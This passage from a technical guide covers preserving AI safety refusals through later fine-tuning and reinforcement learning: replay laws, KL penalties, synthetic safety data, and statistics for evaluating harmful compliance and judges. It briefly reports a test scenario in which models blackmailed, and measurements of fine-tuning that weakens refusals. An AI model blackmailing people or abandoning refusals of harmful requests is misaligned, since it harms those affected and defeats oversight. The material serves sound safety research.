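When a later stage is unavoidable, the developer has to decide how much earlier data to replay in it. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured this for pretraining data. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, with pretraining data making up 0% to 5% of the mixture. Across 1,500 runs, the following formula predicted the pretraining loss after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

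L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L₀ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The constants A, B, E, α and β depend on the kind of text. The middle term is the forgetting that replay can reduce, which grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. E, about 0.05 or 0.06, remains even with pure pretraining data, because fine-tuning at a constant learning rate undoes some of the benefit of gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining.

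B measures how effective replay is. A share p has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. Putting the published constants into the formula for a model of 334 million parameters and 30 million fine-tuning tokens gives the following values for the middle term:

| Fine-tuning data | B | No pretraining data | 1% pretraining data | Forgetting that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
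| Mathematics problems | 9,135 | 0.374 | 0.013 | 4% |
| Scientific papers | 544 | 0.131 | 0.033 | 25% |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 49% |

Bethune and colleagues say that 1% of pretraining data prevents forgetting. That is nearly true for mathematics, which differs most from the pretraining data. For Wikipedia, half of the forgetting remains, but there was little forgetting to begin with.

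The replayed data also has to be varied. At a share of 1%, one typical run had used only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by the time it reached its best validation loss. When the researchers limited the pretraining data further and fine-tuned for longer, the model trained on the same tokens many times, overfitted them and forgot more of the other pretraining data.

### Whether the law extends to refusals

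The law does not directly cover refusals, because they barely affect the average loss on web text. A developer could replay 1% of web text and keep the pretraining loss nearly constant, and the model could still stop refusing harmful requests. The replayed data has to include safety examples to protect refusals.

A law of the same form might hold for safety loss when safety data is replayed, but nobody fitted one in these experiments. There are several reasons to doubt that the same constants or the 1% rule would apply to safety data.

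A model can start to comply about half the time while the average loss on its refusals barely rises, as in the earlier example of a refusal whose first token becomes uncertain. A rise that small would barely be noticeable in pretraining loss.

Data quality also matters, and the formula doesn't account for it. In Zhang and colleagues' DataRx experiments, a safety share of about 1% made Llama much safer when the examples came from Aegis, but much less safe when they came from BeaverTails. In Yi and colleagues' SafeGrad experiments, where the fine-tuning data itself contained harmful answers, even a 9% safety share was not enough to keep the model safe.

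Larger models may sometimes forget more, although the law predicts that they forget less. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models on 1,000 examples with LoRA. The average score on six general tests fell by 9.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter one.

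A 1% share is therefore a sensible minimum to test when the safety data is good and the new data is harmless, but it is not a safe default.

### Replay with a divergence penalty

Replay can use the ordinary loss or, as in SafeGrad, a KL penalty on changes in the model's predictions. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the total loss is

L = L_task + λ · KL(P₀ ‖ P)

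where P₀ and P are the next-token distributions of the original model and the model in training, both measured on the replayed text.

The two losses behave differently because their output gradients differ. With the ordinary loss, the gradient is pᵥ − tᵥ, the predicted probability minus the target probability. The KL penalty averages this gradient over the tokens the original model might have produced, which gives pᵥ − p⁰ᵥ, where p⁰ᵥ is the original model's probability. This average is zero until the model starts to change.

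Suppose a chat model begins 95% of its refusals with "I", and the replayed safety set comes from another model whose refusals begin with "Sorry". If the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 2%, the ordinary loss starts with a gradient of −0.98 on that token's logit. The model already refuses, but this loss trains it to word its refusals differently, which the KL penalty does not do.

Marek and colleagues saw a similar difference when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they replayed either another model's pretraining data or text that Llama had generated. The KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting with both, but using the ordinary loss on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay.

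Riemer and colleagues combined the two approaches differently, replaying ordinary web text with the next-token loss and applying the KL penalty separately, with a coefficient β. The table shows averages over five tasks and four model sizes. Scores are in points, and a negative loss means the general score improved.

| Replayed examples per task example | β | General score lost | Task score gained |
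|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A small penalty with three replayed examples per task example reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing what the model learned. A penalty ten times larger eliminated forgetting, but the model learned less.

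Replaying another source's text with the ordinary loss reduced forgetting by two thirds in one group's experiments and increased it in the other's. The two groups also disagree about self-generated text, which Riemer and colleagues found too uniform to help much. The models, tasks and fine-tuning methods all differed, so the cause of these disagreements is unclear.

Replay has limits even with a good penalty. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English. One with 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, so it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting but needed more steps, while replay allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting.

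None of these measurements included refusals. A KL penalty protects behaviour only on text similar to what it is applied to, so the replayed prompts would have to include harmful requests to protect refusals. The penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes, as in SafeGrad.

### GR-SAP

Most developers who release a model's parameters do not release the safety data used to train it. Marek and colleagues obtained replay text by prompting the model with only the start-of-document marker, and Llama generated research abstracts, stories and code. Such text would contain few harmful requests. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a more targeted method.

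1. Prompt the chat model to write safety-related requests on chosen topics, then have it answer them.
2. Remove requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off topic.
3. Use a safety classifier to find unsafe answers, and replace them with safe ones.
4. Mix the resulting examples into the fine-tuning data at 10% of all examples. Where possible, half of them should be requests that the model originally answered unsafely.

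Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on five tasks covering mathematics, common sense and medicine. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over the tasks and four safety tests. OLMo2 is the only one of these models with public safety data.

| Safety data in the mixture | OLMo2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
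| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Original safety data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

GR-SAP did about as well as the original data on OLMo2, but that model remained very safe even without safety data, so the test could not have shown much difference. Aegis made OLMo2 less safe, perhaps because the responses in Aegis were less cautious than the model's own. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a point with GR-SAP. The main exception was Mistral, which fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of pronoun meaning.

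Replay in the strict sense contributed little to the Llama result. Training on the model's own unrevised answers gave a harmful compliance rate of 5.91%, close to the 6.28% without safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, and revising them lowered it to 0.58%. On one jailbreak test, the fine-tuned model scored below 1%, down from 10.5% before fine-tuning. Most of the improvement therefore came from new training on requests that the model had failed, much as in DataRx. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which such training could increase.

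More synthetic data was not always better. Raising its share from 10% to 30% increased Llama's compliance on the same jailbreak test from 0.9% to 8.1% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. Another possible reason is that fewer than a tenth of the synthetic answers were unsafe, so a larger sample would soon run out of revised answers and fill up with the model's unrevised ones. The paper's theoretical bound on the loss of safety falls steadily as the share rises, so it doesn't help in choosing the share.

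*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes replay at a larger scale, in a 120-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Welsh, British culture and terminal use. Replay data from three sources made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal tasks were long. None of the sources was a dedicated set of refusals. On AgentHarm, a test with 110 harmful tasks for AI agents, the harm score fell slightly, from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on. The replay may have helped, but there was no run without it for comparison. The original model was also already so compliant with harmful requests that we can learn little from this test about preserving refusals.

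### Alternating between safety and task data

Lisa, which did worse than plain mixing in Yi and colleagues' tests, keeps safety and task data in separate phases. It trains for some steps on safety data, then for some steps on the user's task, and repeats. Long phases let the model drift towards whichever dataset it is currently using. To limit this, Lisa adds a proximal term to the loss in each phase:

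L_phase(θ) + (ρ/2) |θ − θ_prev|²

Here θ_prev denotes the parameters at the end of the previous phase. The term adds ρ(θ − θ_prev) to the gradient, which pulls the parameters back towards θ_prev.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with safety loss ½θ² and task loss ½(θ − 1)², so that safety is best at 0 and the task at 1. Training on an equal mixture would settle at 0.5. If each phase instead runs until its own loss is as low as possible, θ ends up alternating between ρ/(1 + 2ρ) after a safety phase and (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ) after a task phase.

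| ρ | After a safety phase | After a task phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Without the proximal term, each phase completely undoes the one before. A strong term makes the alternation close to ordinary mixing, so the method has no obvious advantage when a developer can put both kinds of data in the same batch. It is more useful when the two datasets need different software or sequence lengths, in which case the run should use short phases and end with a safety phase.

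### Persistence through reinforcement learning

Many models go through reinforcement learning after SFT, which may weaken safety behaviour if the rewards concern only mathematics or code. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as a way to improve reasoning without making a model less safe. In Tülu 3, safety fell slightly in the 8B model during this stage and rose slightly in the 405B model.

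Zhao and colleagues tested this with GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. When they used only general prompts and no safety rewards, models without mid-training ended up substantially less safe than those trained with safety prompts and rewards. Mid-trained models kept much of their safety.

Besides the conversations giving ethical advice, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and trained on them as ordinary text before SFT. Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail in their test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

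They then started reinforcement learning from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three had first trained on the constitution documents, then had either general SFT, SFT on harmlessness, or SFT on questions about the model's values. The advantage from the documents and high-quality SFT lasted throughout reinforcement learning, and the models kept improving. The reinforcement learning itself targeted harmlessness, so the result shows that early training adds to later safety training, but not whether the gains would survive a long stage of training on mathematics and code.

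### Mixing safety prompts into reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on using a small share of safety data in reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard training mixture with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. They trained a baseline on the standard mixture alone with the same amount of compute. The model trained on the modified mixture scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a significant decline.

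The reward mattered more than the prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the original rewards, but none did when they rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations. The safety share of a reinforcement learning mixture should therefore count only prompts whose rewards depend on safe behaviour.

They also tested durability by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. A general misalignment score fell by 0.08 in the model trained on beneficial traits and by 0.36 in the comparison model. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general.

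For refusals, the reward also has to discourage over-refusal. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) gives a response to a harmful prompt 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. A response to a harmless prompt earns 1 only if it is safe and is not a refusal. The training signal for each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

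This signal disappears when every response in a group earns the same reward. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and samples eight responses to each, only about 8% of the groups contain an unsafe response. If 5% of prompts are safety prompts, fewer than 0.4% of all prompts provide any signal about refusing. The signal grows if refusals weaken, so the mixture partly corrects itself, as in SFT. In a group with one unsafe response out of eight, the unsafe response has a signal of −2.6 and each safe one has +0.4.

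Safety training with reinforcement learning may also damage other skills less than SFT does. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports better safety and reasoning with reinforcement learning than with SFT on safety data. Riemer and colleagues mention a likely reason from earlier work, which is that the model changes less because reinforcement learning trains on its own responses and usually includes a KL penalty.

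### Setting up replay for a later stage

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who is about to train an already safe model on new data.

1. Before the new run, have the model answer a varied set of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. Store its responses and token probabilities.
2. Use the KL penalty on responses that are already good. Rewrite the bad ones and use the ordinary loss on them, since a KL penalty would preserve the failure.
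3. Try safety shares of about 1%, 5% and 10% of examples, and convert each to a share of tokens. Stop increasing the share when held-out safety no longer improves or over-refusal begins to rise.
4. In reinforcement learning, log how many safety prompts produce both good and bad responses. Replace prompts that the model always handles correctly with harder ones, but keep a few of the easy ones to detect forgetting.
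5. If other people will fine-tune the model, compare placements after a short trial run on harmless data as well as before it. Give every version the same safety examples and the same number of exposures, so that only the timing differs.

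## Testing whether the safety behaviour held

A model can show a low harmful compliance rate after training even if the safety data did not work. The model might have been just as safe without it, the test might have too few requests to reveal failures, or the judge might have miscounted them. The behaviour might also disappear in the next round of fine-tuning. Researchers can check for each of these problems with a few extra models and a larger test.

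### The test procedure

1. Run every test on the starting model. For a chat model, this shows how much safety there was to lose.
2. Train a control without safety data, using extra capability examples in its place so that both runs have the same number of steps. The control shows what the safety data contributed, which can't be much if the control is already safe, as OLMo2 was in the GR-SAP experiments.
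3. Measure harmful compliance on requests from a source that the training data did not use. Include plain requests, jailbreaks and harmful requests written in the format of each large capability source. Set some aside until the mixture is final.
4. Measure over-refusal on harmless look-alikes and on ordinary requests.
5. Measure each capability separately, on tests where the starting model scores well above chance.
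6. Fine-tune the starting model, the control and the finished model on the same ordinary data, then repeat steps 3 to 5.

A capability test can reveal damage from safety training only if the model would otherwise score above chance. Menezes and colleagues report that the Manacá model scored 20% to 25% on three Brazilian multiple-choice exams, about what guessing would give, so those exams could not have revealed any damage. On an instruction-following test, the model's strictest score fell from 27.8% before the safety stage to 22.2% after it. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 36 prompts, in which case the difference is two prompts.

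The tests should use the same prompt template as users' requests will. When Menezes and colleagues tested an early version of Manacá with unfamiliar chat templates, it went off topic and answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo. Incoherent answers to harmful requests need their own label because they are not evidence of safety. Cao and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text.

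Step 6 can use Cao and colleagues' recipe, which takes little compute (200 steps of LoRA on 1,600 Alpaca examples). It raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points across seven chat models. In the runs that weakened refusals, much of the weakening happened within the first 25 steps, so an early checkpoint is worth testing too. Training all the parameters is a harsher test. It left Llama-3.1-8B complying with 54% to 84% of harmful requests, compared with 34% to 59% after LoRA on the same kinds of data.

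### How many test items are needed

If a model complies with a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all n independent test requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a test with no failures leaves compliance rates up to about 3/n plausible. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Requests, all refused | Highest plausible compliance rate |
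|---|---|
| 16 | 19% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 218 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Menezes and colleagues used 16 harmful requests while developing Manacá, including when they compared different shares of general data, and 218 for the final test. A model that refused all 16 could still comply with nearly 20% of such requests.

Testing for rarer harms takes far more requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 138 refusals in a row halve the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 refusals reduce the odds by only 23%. A strong attack can provide much more evidence per attempt if it usually works on unsafe models and seldom on safe ones. With success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 refusals do in distinguishing a 0.1% harm rate from 0.05%.

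Comparing two models also takes more requests than most small tests contain. The table shows how many requests per model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True compliance rates | Requests per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |

All these numbers apply only if the requests are independent. Fifty requests, each written in five wordings, provide less evidence than 250 separate requests, because a model that fails one wording of a request is likely to fail the others.

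### Wilson intervals and paired tests

In the final test, an automatic check found no refusal in 6 of Manacá's 218 responses, or 2.8%. The usual 95% confidence interval is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which gives 0.6% to 4.9%. This formula works poorly for rates near zero, and it gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations with 100 questions that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

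The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p. With z = 1.96, its limits are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 6 failures in 218, this gives 1.3% to 5.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it, or a Bayesian interval, for small tests.

Menezes and colleagues read the six apparent failures and found four refusals in unexpected wording and one real failure, leaving one response unexplained. They therefore give the true compliance rate as 1 in 218, with a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 2.6%. But they describe checking only those six responses. Some of the other 212 may have begun with a refusal and then helped anyway, so a fair audit would sample both groups.

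When two models answer the same prompts, a paired test is usually more sensitive than a comparison of their overall rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. The McNemar test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If there is no real difference between the models, each is equally likely to do better on any of those prompts.

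Manacá refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts. Suppose a new version refuses 29 of the same prompts.

- If 15 refusals overlap, only the old version refuses 2 prompts and only the new one refuses 14. The chance of a split at least this uneven in 16 coin tosses is 0.4%, so over-refusal has probably risen.
- If none overlap, the split is 17 to 29. The chance is now about 10%, which is weak evidence of a rise.

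The second case is plausible. Tucano2-qwen, another Portuguese model, refused 17 of the 184 prompts, as Manacá did, but none of the same ones. Because models with the same over-refusal rate can have different faults, a developer should read the prompts on which models disagree as well as count them.

### Variation between runs

More test prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, three runs that differed only in random seed had harmful compliance rates a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five seeds, and harmful compliance after four epochs ranged from 73% to 82%.

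A typical range of 5 points across three seeds implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference between two mixtures is then about ±7 points with three seeds each and ±4 with five. Many of the experiments on safety data use a single run per mixture, which is not enough to distinguish a small effect from chance.

Responses also vary when the model samples its tokens at random. Fraser and colleagues show one model refusing a racist request in one sample and fulfilling it in another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures clustered in a small set of prompts, while 82% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three samples. But a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three, and it takes about 22 samples to reduce that chance to 10%.

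Rerunning the tests on the unchanged starting model shows how much of a difference is noise. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of the safety cost of running models with fewer active parts, reran the tests with the prompts in four shuffled orders and counted how many labels changed. It also fixed the analysis for one test set before generating any responses to it, which prevents researchers from later choosing a measure that happens to favour the new method.

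### Separating count from proportion

Three runs can show whether the number of safety examples or their share of the mixture matters more for a particular model. The step counts assume one epoch with batches of 64.

| Run | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,563 |
| Diluted | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 15,625 |
| Scaled-up | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 15,625 |

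The small and diluted runs should use the same 1,000 safety examples, drawn at random from the 10,000 in the scaled-up run. The smaller capability set should also be a random subset of the larger one. Each seed should use a new draw, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky selection.

| Harmful compliance, diluted vs small | Harmful compliance, scaled-up vs small | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
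| Same | Lower | The count matters |
| Higher | Same | The proportion matters |
| Higher | Lower | Both matter |
| Same | Same | 1,000 examples are enough at either share, or the test is too easy |
| Higher | Higher | Longer capability training weakens refusals even at a constant share |
| Lower | Lower | The extra capability data or steps help |

Results should be called "the same" only if the whole interval for the difference lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as 5 points. The lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough. With the variation estimated above, three seeds would be too few to show sameness at that margin, and five would barely be enough. The test also needs requests on which the small run sometimes fails, because three models that refuse everything can't be told apart.

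The larger runs have ten times as many steps, which could itself change the result. Stopping every run at 1,563 steps would ruin the design. The diluted run would have seen only about 100 safety examples, and the scaled-up run would have seen the same amounts of data as the small one. It is better to keep one full epoch and add three checks:

- Train on the small mixture for ten epochs. This matches the scaled-up run in steps and in total exposures to safety data. If the two are equally safe, more training explains the gain. If the scaled-up run is safer, the gain comes from having more distinct examples.
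- Train on each amount of capability data without safety data. This shows how much a longer run weakens refusals by itself.
- Test the scaled-up run at step 1,563. Its main remaining difference from the small run is the learning-rate schedule, so a large gap in safety points to the schedule.

A developer who can't afford runs of a million examples can divide every amount by ten, but the results may not hold at full scale.

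### A near-perfect training margin with no refusals

Training measures can improve while the model's behaviour stays the same. Menezes and colleagues found this when they tried to make the first generation of Manacá safer with preference training (DPO). Each training pair matched a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. After 153 steps, DPO's measure favoured the refusal in nearly 100% of training pairs, with a margin of 1.03, but the model still refused none of 16 held-out requests. Sixteen requests were enough here, because the rule of three puts the true refusal rate below about 19%.

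The explanation lies in what DPO measures. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

where p and p₀ are the probabilities under the trained and original models, and β was 0.1. The margin is the reward of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer. It therefore measures how far the probabilities have moved, not which response is now more likely.

The refusals' reward reached 0.85, so their log-probability rose by 8.5. If that rise were spread evenly over 60 tokens, each token's log-probability would rise by 0.14. A first token with a probability of 1% would then reach only 1.15%, and the model would still begin by complying. The real gains may not be even, but the example shows why a developer should generate responses during preference training instead of relying on the margin.

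### Judges that decline to score

Menezes and colleagues also found a fault in their judge, Claude, which graded responses on a Portuguese chat test with six safety items. On two of the items, Claude declined to give a score whatever the response said, and the software averaged the other four without warning. The same fault affected all eight of the project's earlier reports on this test. It was easy to miss because the declined requests did not register as errors.

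In a trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked.

Judges probably decline to score responses most often on the most dangerous prompts, so the responses they do score may be unusually easy. Suppose a judge scores 180 of 200 responses and finds 10 harmful. The reported rate is 5.6%, but the true rate could be from 5% to 15%, depending on how many of the missing 20 are harmful. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) records refusals separately from unreadable output. A developer should report both counts for every model and send the missing items to another judge or a person.

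### How the judge changes measured harm

Even when the judge scores everything, its instructions can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or framing moved that rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

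Most of this sensitivity probably comes from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Measured harm on them changed by 39.6 points, while no other category changed by more than 5.4. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was most accurate.

Judges agree more often when requests are clear-cut. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed in 98.7% of cases on whether the model had complied. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges and found them more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

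Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Let θ be the true harm rate, q₁ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of harmless ones that it passes. The measured rate is

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

With θ = 2%, q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 95%, the judge flags 6.7% of responses, most of them harmless. If fine-tuning changes only how the model words its refusals, and this lowers q₀ to 90%, the judge flags 11.6% even though the model is no more harmful.

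*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from responses that people have also labelled, so that θ can be calculated. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labels for every model unless this is justified. In the example, using the old model's q₀ and q₁ for the new model would give a corrected rate of 7.8%, still far above 2%. A developer should therefore have people label a sample of each model's responses, without telling them which model wrote each one.

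### From symptoms to causes

The table lists measurement faults first because they can look like most of the other problems. A developer should rule them out before changing the mixture.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The number of scored responses differs between models | The judge declines or returns unreadable output | Count missing verdicts and rescore those items |
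| Results change with the judge or its wording | Ambiguous requests or judge error | Label a sample by hand and report categories separately |
| Seeds differ more than mixtures do | Too few runs | Add seeds before comparing mixtures |
| The preference margin is high but responses do not change | The margin measures relative change | Test generated responses and try SFT on refusals |
| Safety loss is high on both training and held-out requests | Dilution | Check the safety share of the loss weight, then raise it |
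| Training refusals are nearly perfect but held-out requests succeed | Memorisation or narrow coverage | Add new safety examples instead of copies |
| The model refuses plain requests but not jailbreaks | Missing types of request | Add jailbreak-style safety examples |
| More safety data makes the model less safe | Bad responses in the safety set | Read a sample and replace or remove bad responses |
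| Harmful compliance rises as capability data grows | Gradient conflict, or drift in a longer run | Measure the inner product, then filter capability data or restore the ratio |
| General safety scores hold but one context gets worse | Capability data teaches a habit that is unsafe in that context | Add good answers from that context |
| The model refuses harmless look-alikes | Topic words trigger refusals | Add look-alikes made from the harmful training requests |
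| The model also refuses ordinary requests | Refusals have too much weight | Lower their weight or add general data |
| A skill declines after a separate safety stage | The stage changed parameters that the skill needs | Shorten the stage, add data for that skill or protect its gradient |
| Refusals fail after a short run on ordinary data | The behaviour does not last | Change when safety data enters training, or replay it in later runs |
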